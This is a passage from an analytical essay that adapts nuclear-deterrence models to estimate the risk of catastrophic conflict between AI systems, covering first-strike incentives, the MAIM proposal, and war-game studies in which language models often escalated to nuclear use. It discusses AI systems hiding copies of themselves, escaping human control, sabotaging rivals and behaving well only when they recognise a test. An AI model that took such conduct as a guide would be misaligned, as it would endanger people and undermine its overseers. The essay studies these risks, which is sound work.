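In the earlier example of an ordinary war, two sides dispute 100 units and each loses 10 by fighting. Suppose whoever attacks first wins 90 percent of the time. Attacking first is then worth 90 − 10 = 80 units to either side. No split of 100 units gives both sides 80, so the bargaining range disappears, even if the two sides know everything about each other.

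Now add a chance r that the victim retaliates and does 1,000 units of damage. Attacking first is better than an even split only when:

80 − 1,000r > 50, or r < 3%

Even a side that is certain its rival is about to attack would gain by striking first only if the chance of retaliation, r, was below 8 percent. So retaliation doesn't have to be certain to deter a first strike.

An AI attacker might be sure of escaping retaliation, because it could break into a rival's computers without warning and shut them down. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that the victim might never learn who attacked it, because advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style. A victim that survived would then not know whom to punish.

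An AI system could hide copies of itself in many places, much as a navy hides submarines. But the copies would need computing power to do any damage, and they might all share the weakness that the attacker used. Suppose an attack has a 95 percent chance of disabling each of 100 hidden copies. The chance of losing all of them is 0.6 percent if the copies fail independently, but 95 percent if a single software flaw determines whether they all fail.

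Nuclear weapons themselves may remain a deterrent. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney mentions the argument that even artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that exceeds human ability in everything strategically important, would struggle to disable a whole nuclear arsenal. Governments can keep command systems off outside networks, and dozens of warheads might survive an attack. A standoff between AI systems that nuclear states protect would therefore resemble the Cold War more than a standoff between unprotected systems would.

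There may also be no standoff. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask in a draft paper whether the first very powerful AI system could attack before any rival had a defense. The first system wins if A < L + D, where A is the time it needs to prepare an attack, L is how far the second system is behind, and D is the time the second system needs to prepare a defense. If an attack takes 30 days, a defense takes 3 and the second system is 15 days behind, the defense is ready on day 18 and the attack fails. If an attack takes 6 days and the second system is 60 days behind, the attack succeeds easily.

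Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defenses, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw the defender has missed. With enough resources, defenders might find nearly all the flaws and gain the advantage. They assume that a successful attack permanently disables the victim, so their model leaves out retaliation.

The kind of standoff Torges describes arises only if the second system gets its defense ready in time. If it doesn't, the result could be a catastrophe for everyone except the winner, and an estimate of how often standoffs go wrong would not include that outcome.

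### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) model rivalry over AI on nuclear deterrence. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. The parties are governments rather than AI systems. If one government tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally wider hostilities. Each government would expect this and hold back.

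Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and find that AI lacks most of them or may lack them.

| Nuclear deterrence | AI counterpart, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line | No clear point at which a rival's progress calls for an attack |
| Each side can see an attack coming | Projects may be secret, and their power hard to judge |
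| The victim knows who attacked | The attacker may be impossible to identify |
| The ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Unclear |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and the owner can rebuild |
| Weapons do not launch themselves | AI systems may escape human control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments do not yet think this way |

The left column makes nuclear deterrence look slightly more reliable than it is, since early-warning systems have several times reported attacks that were not happening. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that some of these features don't matter for MAIM. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishing an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it is finished. The fear of losing a project can deter a government even if the saboteur would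 stay anonymous, and MAIM doesn't require weapons that can survive a first strike.

This is a good answer on attribution, but it also weakens the comparison with the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, so the long peace between nuclear states is poor evidence that MAIM would be stable.

The threshold for sabotage is harder to defend. Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting it at AI research done entirely by AI systems, which they expect to take months or years to produce superintelligence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this leaves little margin for error. AI's contribution to research also grows gradually, so there may never be an obvious moment to act. A model that is better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too.

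Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Attackers can also easily tell whether they are attacking a power grid, whereas a company improving its models might not know that it was approaching a rival's limit.

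Governments also may not be able to see how close a rival is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit, and an article from West Point's Modern War Institute treats this difficulty as one of the most obvious limits of the nuclear analogy. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade governments to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. That seems right, but it doesn't show that MAIM would solve the problem.

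Critics also doubt that sabotage would work well enough. According to MIRI, developers could restart training from the last undamaged version of a model. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed progress. MIRI admits that these exercises are a small sample. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that advanced AI currently needs chips from fragile supply chains and huge data centers that are hard to hide or move underground.

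Even reliable sabotage might not deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a government loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so it might as well keep going and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that early, limited sabotage would still push a government toward safer methods and make it spend money on protection. MIRI thinks a rival would probably have to threaten punishment beyond destroying the project, which would make escalation more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns of a similar danger if developers learn to block hacking and covert sabotage, since MAIM would then depend on the threat of missile attacks.

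Delaney puts the chance that pressure of this kind will slow AI development by at least six months at about 25 percent. This combines three estimates:

- a 70 percent chance that China comes to expect that American superintelligence would leave it nearly powerless
- a 60 percent chance that China would then attack American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by six months
- a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down

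The same numbers imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That would not necessarily lead to war, because the United States might just continue its work in better-protected data centers. Delaney gives no time period for these estimates, so nobody can convert them to annual probabilities.

A confrontation over MAIM would resemble a nuclear crisis much more than a standoff between AI systems would, because human leaders with nuclear weapons would be making the decisions. If MAIM kept rival projects at a similar level, it would lower L in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. One system would be less likely to defeat all the others, and a standoff between two comparable systems would be more likely.

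### Attacks that do less damage, or more

A leader who orders a nuclear attack on a city knows it will kill many people. An AI system might be able to disable a rival's data centers without directly killing anyone, which makes such an attack easier to contemplate.

Less destructive conflict could be more frequent without doing more harm overall. In the earlier brinkmanship example, reducing the damage from 1,000 units to 100 raised the risk a side would accept from 2 percent to 17 percent. The expected damage fell slightly, from about 20 units to 17. But these figures include only the damage the side cares about. A nuclear war would kill the leaders' own citizens, whereas an AI system might give no weight to people who lost electricity or hospital care because of its attack.

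A precise attack might also lead to wider destruction. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. And if advanced AI leads to weapons worse than nuclear ones, as Torges thinks possible, the damage could be greater than in any nuclear war. So the chance of a conflict between AI systems is a weaker guide to the likely harm than the chance of a large nuclear exchange is.

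### Decisions in seconds

Kennedy had nearly a week to think before he announced the blockade of Cuba, and in that time he turned away from air strikes. A whole standoff between AI systems might take less time than one meeting of his advisers. The systems could think faster too, so their decisions need not be hasty. But the delay in 1962 also gave Khrushchev time to respond, and both leaders time to discover that the other wanted a way out.

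In the false-alarm model by Barrett and colleagues, about 40 percent of false alarms are still unexplained after 3 minutes of checking, and 95 percent would be after 10 seconds. But if automated checks were a hundred times as fast as human staff, less than 1 percent would remain unexplained after 10 seconds. Speed is therefore most dangerous when decisions speed up more than checks do. Some checks are hard to speed up, such as calling the other side's leader to ask what is going on.

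Governments may still hand decisions to AI because they fear losing to a faster rival. This could end badly even if the leaders were cautious and the systems loyal. The leaders might see a system excel at most tasks and wrongly assume it would also handle a crisis well. The system might then persuade them to adopt an automatic threat. If the other side had done the same and the threats conflicted, the fighting could move too fast for anyone to intervene.

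One objection is that a system good enough to run a nuclear arsenal should be able to foresee this danger and warn its leaders. This objection is strong if the leaders have tested the system's forecasts about conflict, but weaker if competition has pushed them to use the system before testing those forecasts.

The American and Chinese presidents discussed human control of AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. As AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. He also described the agreement more narrowly, as covering "major military actions". An automatic response to a cyberattack might fall under the first description but not the second.

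The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general. In it, Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the account does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

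A person with ten seconds to approve an AI system's recommendation is "involved", but can do little except trust it. A rule that gave people hours to decide would do more to recreate the conditions of 1962, but each side would have to believe that the other was following it. In September, the two presidents had also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a channel can help in a crisis only if the crisis lasts long enough for people to use it.

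### Many systems, perhaps much alike

Nine states have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 pairs, and most of these pairs have no serious quarrel. A hundred AI systems would make 4,950 pairs, and they might deal with one another constantly. Most of these dealings would be harmless, and perhaps only a few systems could do catastrophic damage. But if dangerous standoffs happened even once a month, each would have to be far safer than a nuclear crisis to keep the annual risk as low as it is for nuclear war. Hellman's figures for grave nuclear crises imply a 0.17 percent annual probability of war. Twelve standoffs a year would match that probability if each had about a 1 in 7,200 chance of ending in catastrophe.

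Frequent contact might also make each standoff safer. Systems that often had minor disputes could develop conventions for settling them, which nuclear states have had few chances to do. Researchers would also have far more cases to study, although small disputes might not show how the systems would behave when much more was at stake.

AI systems may also be much more alike than governments, because developers use similar training methods and run many copies of the same model. Suppose 100 systems each face one dangerous standoff, and each has a 1 percent chance of having a flaw that leads to disaster. If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 percent. If the systems all share one design, they either all have the flaw or all lack it, so there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 standoffs end in disaster and a 99 percent chance that none do.

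The average number of disasters is one in both cases. The shared design is safer if a single disaster would end civilization, but a variety of designs might be better if people could survive one disaster and learn from it. A shared flaw could also stay hidden for a long time if it appeared only in conditions none of the systems had yet met, such as a real war.

Similarity could help two systems avoid a commitment race. In the earlier example, each system locked in a large demand because it was 99.5 percent sure the other would hold back. A system that knew its rival was a copy of itself should expect the rival to reason as it did, and would see that committing would probably lead to war.

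Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think many powerful systems would probably be safer for humanity than one. Suppose each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 90 percent chance that it doesn't share them. If many systems survive, about a tenth of them should be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that long wars between the systems could cancel this advantage, since people might die as bystanders. The argument also depends on the systems' values varying independently. If the systems were all trained similarly, perhaps all or none of them would share human values.

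### Fear, taboo and refusal

Kennedy and Khrushchev had reason to fear that a nuclear war would kill them, their families and much of their countries. An AI system with copies elsewhere might have no such fear. If it had goals to pursue, it would still have a reason to survive, but it might readily risk one copy.

Leaders who consider using nuclear weapons also face a taboo that has lasted since 1945. In AI conflict, a similar taboo covers only some kinds of attack. Delaney notes that a missile attack on another country's data centers would go far beyond what governments now accept, but that cyberattacks are already normal. The taboo is therefore weakest for the attacks an AI system could carry out most easily. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more willing to accept sabotage once they understand the danger of superintelligence. If so, MAIM would weaken one of the few existing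 restraints.

Nuclear safety has sometimes depended on one person's refusal, as when Vasili Arkhipov persuaded the captain of the submarine B-59 to wait. Suppose a launch requires three officers to agree, and each would agree half the time. If they judge independently, all three will agree one time in eight. Three copies of an AI system with the same information would probably all agree or all refuse, so they would launch about half the time. Requiring several AI systems to agree would therefore add little safety unless developers deliberately made them different.

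Training might make AI systems more restrained than people. Developers can put a system through thousands of simulated crises, and it need not get tired, feel humiliated or worry about what a political officer will report. They can then copy a cautious system everywhere, whereas no navy could put an officer as cautious as Arkhipov on every submarine. Delaney mentions that the United States could require its AI systems never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build a new system without this rule, but thinks the country may be reluctant to limit itself so much.

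Other governments could be just as reluctant. One that relies on the threat of retaliation may not want a system known to refuse, because rivals could then attack more safely. In the example at the start of this comparison, lowering the chance of retaliation from 5 to 2 percent would make a first strike better than an even split. Developers also can't stage a real nuclear crisis to find out whether a system's restraint would hold, and a system might behave well in a simulation only because it recognized the test. The closest evidence so far comes from language models playing war games.

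## Simulated crises played by language models

Researchers have been putting language models in charge of fictional countries to see what they do in a crisis. In one of the first such studies, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) found that most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. In rare cases, an arms race ended in nuclear use. Nuclear use was far more common two years later in a tournament run by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London.

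### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a tournament in which language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the other side's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could react to the other until the next turn.

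The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, which ran from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. Payne gave each action a score between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. Payne also added accidents. Once a side's actions reached the nuclear part of the ladder, each action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of jumping one to three steps higher, and only that side knew the jump was unintended.

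| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of nuclear use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of threats against cities (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). In the exception, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

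The 95 percent may be slightly too high. It covers any action that scored 450 or more, and the ladder places two threats against cities above the first nuclear strikes. A player could therefore count as having used a nuclear weapon after only threatening to. (The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to a different result that happens to have the same percentage.)

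All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. In one, a game about fear of a first strike, Gemini chose it on the fourth turn. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the accident rule raised to the maximum. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that accidents could only make actions more severe. There were 46 accidents, and Payne's totals include their effects.

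No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of moves.

Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made the other side back down. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that opponents de-escalated 25 percent of the time after nuclear use. In Payne's paper, that figure covers all nuclear-level moves, including mere signals. For moves at 450 or above, the paper gives 18 percent in one place and 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) in another.

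Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels they went further than its signals in 60 to 70 percent of cases. Opponents could see this record and still failed to adjust. Players had no way to prove their intentions or bind themselves to a promise. Governments in a crisis have the same difficulty telling a bluff from a real threat.

### What deadlines changed

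Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Six of those twelve ended well before the deadline because one side had won outright. If neither side had won by the deadline, whoever held more territory won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in one of its six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six games out of eight.

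In one of these games, the two sides competed for mineral deposits. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, chose a limited nuclear strike, and won. It had acknowledged the danger of retaliation but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

A final turn changes the incentives in a way that a real deadline usually wouldn't, because nobody can retaliate after the game is over. A government that fires a nuclear weapon an hour before a treaty expires could still face retaliation the next day.

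The scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening stories. In one, Payne told the players that the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack and that whoever hesitated faced total annihilation. In another, defeat meant the overthrow of the government. The scenarios without deadlines were about alliances and the rise and decline of great powers. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the story, but thinks the deadline is the likelier cause because each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios.

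### Whether the game rewarded escalation

The LessWrong post also objects that Payne's game favored aggression, and the rules largely support this objection. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A player who proposed a ceasefire while the other side attacked would therefore lose territory. The rules counted all-out nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn, so a side that chose it alone could win.

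Many of the scenario descriptions encouraged escalation. Depending on the scenario, Payne told the players that backing down would make allies defect, that the mineral contest was winner-takes-all, or that survival required "decisive nuclear action". Some descriptions also contained cautions. One included a reminder that the nuclear taboo exists for good reason, followed by a statement that all options must be considered.

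In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a shorter account of the study, Payne adds that the models had been reminded how devastating nuclear war would be. However, they were also told that nuclear options required careful consideration but "could be important strategic tools when vital interests are at stake", according to a line from the game's code that a commenter quoted in a forum discussion of the study, which nick238 started under the same title.

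Payne also responds to the related worry that the Cold War setting primed the models to act out history. Each model played both countries, and the models behaved very differently in the same setting, which is decent evidence that the setting did not determine their moves. It is weaker evidence against the complaint about scoring, because every model played under the same rules, which could have pushed them all to escalate. However, the long, quiet game between two copies of GPT-5.2 shows that the rules did not force the models to escalate.

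The scoring matters even more for the comparison with AI standoffs. Payne describes the contest as zero-sum. Apart from avoiding mutual destruction, the players had almost nothing to gain from a deal, so the results are weak evidence about bargaining failure.

### The same model in a different test

GPT-5.2 also took part in a larger study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios written by experts. In each scenario, the model acted as an adviser to a real nuclear state and chose one of three options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The models earned no points for any answer.

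Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats appeared in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

Payne's 95 percent is higher partly because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each across both players. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include at least one use. Reaching 95 percent would take about 9 percent per decision. That is consistent with the LessWrong post's interpretation of Payne's figures, in which even the most aggressive model chose actions at this level at most 11 percent of the time. So the models in Payne's games were perhaps five times as likely per decision to use nuclear weapons, and some of that gap may come from threats that Payne's count included.

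The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models recommended nuclear threats or use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

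League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game in which models could write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long border dispute. When the models set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used.

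They suggest that a game's objectives, rather than the models, may cause escalation, but they ran each version only a few times and admit that they can't tell. Their first two versions differed from Payne's game in both the goals and the form of the moves, but their third changed only the goal, so the goal is a plausible cause.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) attribute the models' escalation to their training texts. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve and much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Deterrence also depends on governments appearing willing to use nuclear weapons, so they exaggerate that willingness in public and keep their doubts private. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could learn from such texts how to pursue a goal it has been given.

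### Comparisons with people and attempts at deals

No human players took part in Payne's game, so it is hard to know whether people would have played more cautiously. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers either. They cite a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and others in which both models and experts played a US–China war game. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', but that game had no nuclear options.

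Nuclear use in computerized war games predates language models. A policy brief from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, cites a 2021 study which found that past war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. The computers in those games worked nothing like language models, so the games themselves, or the lack of anyone who feared the outcome, may have contributed.

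The repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments that Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran in 2025 come closer to bargaining. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative and did very badly among hostile opponents, while Google's Gemini exploited players who cooperated. Both players could gain by cooperating in these games, but neither could threaten the other with anything like a war.

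Payne's nuclear game included explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of 285 such threats. Some of them might have de-escalated anyway, so this figure does not measure how often the threats worked.

A small check by Jensen and colleagues suggests that a fixed list of options can hide a willingness to make deals. On questions about arms control, models normally had to choose between cooperating and refusing, and two of them refused about 70 percent of the time. When the researchers added "none of the above" and asked for an alternative, models chose that option in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. Payne's ladder included a ceasefire and several kinds of withdrawal, but no option to offer half of the territory in exchange for peace.

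### Why the games give no yearly rate

Payne's games all began in a crisis, so at best they could show how likely nuclear use is once a crisis has started. Estimating an annual probability would also require knowing how often such crises happen, which no simulation can show.

Even the conditional figure depends on which scenarios the researcher picks. GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in 64 percent of its fourteen appearances because eight of them had deadlines. If only two had, the same behavior would have produced a rate of 29 percent. Nobody knows what mix of scenarios would represent real crises between governments, let alone standoffs between AI systems.

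There were also too few games to measure how often the worst outcome happens. One deliberate all-out attack in 21 games is consistent with a true rate of about 0.1 to 24 percent, even for these models under these rules. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes follow-up research that uses more concrete scenarios, such as a crisis over Taiwan in 2030, because abstract games offer limited insight into how real crises escalate. More realistic scenarios would help researchers study wars between governments, but would not make the players more like AI systems in a dispute of their own.

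### Playing a leader and pursuing a goal

Panda and Reddie argue that games between models show how models behave, not how people would. That would make the games useful for studying conflict between AI systems, but the models were playing people. Payne gave one leader a reputation for being unpredictable and dramatic, with a high tolerance for risk. When a model playing that leader wrote that its unpredictable reputation would keep the enemy guessing, it was at least partly acting out the role it had been given.

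Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the situation. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic war games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened. A standoff between AI systems would have no history to repeat, so it is unclear what a model would rely on instead.

The games may exaggerate the danger, because a model that plays a president loses nothing when fictional cities burn. A system that needed data centers and electricity to achieve its own goals would have good reason to avoid a war that destroyed them. But if League and Dawson are right about objectives, a system determined to get its way might act more like Red in their third game than in the first two. It could also have learned habits of threat and escalation from the same human writing, and might apply them on its own behalf.

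League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with a single model, varying whether players receive a goal and whether they choose moves from a list. This could show how much of the escalation in earlier studies came from the rules. It would not show how a system would behave if the goal were its own and it knew the war was real.

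## Turning a nuclear estimate into an estimate for AI

War games between language models can't supply an annual probability of catastrophic conflict between AI systems, so an estimate has to come from elsewhere. The simplest approach is to use a nuclear estimate, such as the experts' 0.24 percent a year. A more careful approach is to keep the structure of the nuclear models but use new figures. A third is to take only the lessons about how such estimates go wrong.

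### Borrowing the number

Using a nuclear figure for AI means placing AI standoffs in the same reference class as nuclear ones. That choice can largely determine the estimate before anyone has looked at AI. The great powers fought two world wars between 1900 and 1945, or about one every 23 years. They have fought none since 1955, when each superpower could retaliate against the other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 61 active armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in data going back to 1946. Some conflict is practically certain every year if the reference class is all armed disputes, but catastrophe looks almost impossible if the class is all failed negotiations, because most of those end without violence.

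The choice of reference class can change the estimate greatly. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. The class based on what happened to other species when a much more capable one appeared has a weighted average of 6.7 percent. The class of known threats to humanity, such as asteroids, has an average of 0.005 percent. Across all the classes and ways of combining them, the starting estimate runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

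Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep responding with the reference class it prefers. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows which comparison someone must rely on to get a high or low figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that extinction from AI has no useful reference class. They contrast it with an example from Tetlock, the possible exit of Greece from the eurozone. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could still treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. A failed bargain between AI systems seems to fall between these two cases, because it would be a familiar kind of dispute between new kinds of parties.

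The best argument for choosing the two superpowers after 1955 is that they match the standoff Torges describes. Each could ruin the other, and both would have preferred almost any deal to a nuclear war. Great powers before 1945 could hope to gain by winning a war, so many of their wars would not count as bargaining failures in Torges's sense. Armed disputes and failed negotiations in general also match less well, because in most armed disputes at least one side cannot destroy the other, and most failed negotiations involve no threat of violence.

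This match is close, but it rests on only one pair of states and very few grave crises. The peace may also have depended on conditions that AI systems would lack. Kempkey and colleagues argue that no proxy war grew into a great-power war during the Cold War because governments managed a constantly high risk, sometimes only barely. The two sides could talk directly, had hours to decide, and recognized each other's nuclear red lines. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that very fast technological progress could remove some of the conditions that keep the peace today. If AI systems could not count on being able to retaliate, a better comparison might be the great powers before 1945, whose record is far worse.

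A more hopeful reference class comes from nature. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that when agents with conflicting goals have power over one another, they overwhelmingly end up cooperating, avoiding conflict or ignoring each other. The post is about humans and AI, but the argument would also cover two AI systems. It is weak evidence about rare disasters, though, because "overwhelmingly" could mean 999 times in 1,000, which would not be very reassuring if dangerous encounters were common.

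Even with the right reference class, copying the annual figure for nuclear war would be a mistake, because that figure depends partly on how often governments get into crises. There is no reason to think AI systems would get into crises at the same rate.

### Borrowing the structure

The models that break a nuclear war into steps make it possible to change one part of the estimate at a time. For AI, the simplest version is:

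catastrophes per year = standoffs per year × chance that a standoff ends in conflict × chance that the conflict is catastrophic

When the result is small, it is almost the same as the annual probability of at least one catastrophe. The next table compares a nuclear example with two invented AI examples. Nobody has measured any of the AI figures.

| | Nuclear crises | AI standoffs, every conflict catastrophic | AI standoffs, one conflict in ten catastrophic |
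|---|---|---|---|
| How often they happen | 1 in 50 years | 5 a year | 5 a year |
| Chance that one ends in conflict | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that the conflict is catastrophic | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Annual probability of catastrophe | 0.2% | 4.9% | 0.5% |

In the middle column, the chance of getting through all five standoffs safely is 0.99 to the fifth power, or 95.1 percent. Each AI standoff is one-tenth as likely to end in conflict as a nuclear crisis, but the annual risk is about 25 times as high because there are 250 times as many standoffs. Evidence that AI systems handle crises better than governments would therefore not show that the overall risk is lower.

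Kempkey and colleagues use a similar formula for how smaller wars might grow into great-power wars. They multiply the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that the fighting escalates, and the chance that attempts to calm it fail. They call the product the probability of a great-power war given a smaller war, but it is a rate of great-power wars because it includes the rate of smaller wars.

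They put no numbers into the formula and judge only whether AI would raise or lower each factor. They warn that being confident about the direction of an effect does not mean the effect is large. For the risk of people losing control of AI, they drop the formula because they think it would give false precision. The same objection applies to a formula for AI standoffs, which can show which figures are missing but can't supply them.

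### Shared training and the wrong unit of time

The 4.9 percent also assumes that the five standoffs are independent. They would not be if the systems shared a flaw, as in the earlier example of 100 systems with one design. If the 1 percent is the chance that a shared model turns every standoff into a conflict, the chance of conflict in the first year is only 1 percent, and if that year passes peacefully, later years are safe too.

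Over ten years, the independent version gives a 39 percent chance of at least one conflict, and the shared-flaw version gives 1 percent. If developers replaced the model every year and each new model had its own 1 percent chance of such a flaw, the ten-year chance would be 9.6 percent, because the risk would grow with the number of new models rather than the number of standoffs.

Shared training would probably change the 1 percent as well. As Torges argues, systems that different developers build separately are more likely to have clashing ideas of an acceptable deal. So separate development could make each standoff more dangerous while making it less likely that all of them fail at the same time.

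Experience could lower the risk too. Torges imagines two developers whose early systems interact badly. Each adjusts its own system until the problem goes away, perhaps without understanding the cause, and later systems inherit the improvement. Whether this works would depend on how quickly and smoothly AI develops.

A calendar year may also be the wrong unit for fast systems. If AI systems packed ten years of rivalry into one, a crisis that would normally come once in 50 years would come once in five. With a 10 percent chance of war in each crisis, the annual probability of war would be 2 percent instead of 0.2 percent.

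The danger could also be concentrated in a short period. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, a post on LessWrong, describes an unstable transition that ends with one dominant country, a lasting balance of power or an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The post gives about a 50 percent chance that the world will settle into one of these outcomes by the end of 2031. Suppose a transition like this lasts three years and carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, with no risk afterward. The risk is 3.5 percent a year during the transition, but only 0.2 percent a year when averaged over 50 years. The 50-year average resembles a nuclear estimate but doesn't show that all the risk falls within three years.

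A probability per standoff, or for the whole transition, would avoid this problem. Freitas-Groff gives estimates for ten years, for fifty years and per event, since the risk in any fixed period can be smaller than the total. But forecasters would still need to agree on when a standoff ends. At the Carnegie Endowment workshops, nuclear experts mostly expected conflicts to play out quickly, and some thought a one-year limit would barely change their answers. The skilled forecasters mostly expected slower conflicts and said the limit would have lowered their answers.

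### How far the uncertainty spreads

Suppose the annual probability of a major nuclear war is between 0.05 percent, the superforecasters' median for a war that kills more than 10 million people, and 1 percent, Hellman's estimate for a full-scale war. Suppose also that catastrophic conflict between AI systems could be between a tenth as likely and ten times as likely. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives a range of 0.005 to 10 percent a year, or 0.1 to 88 percent over 20 years.

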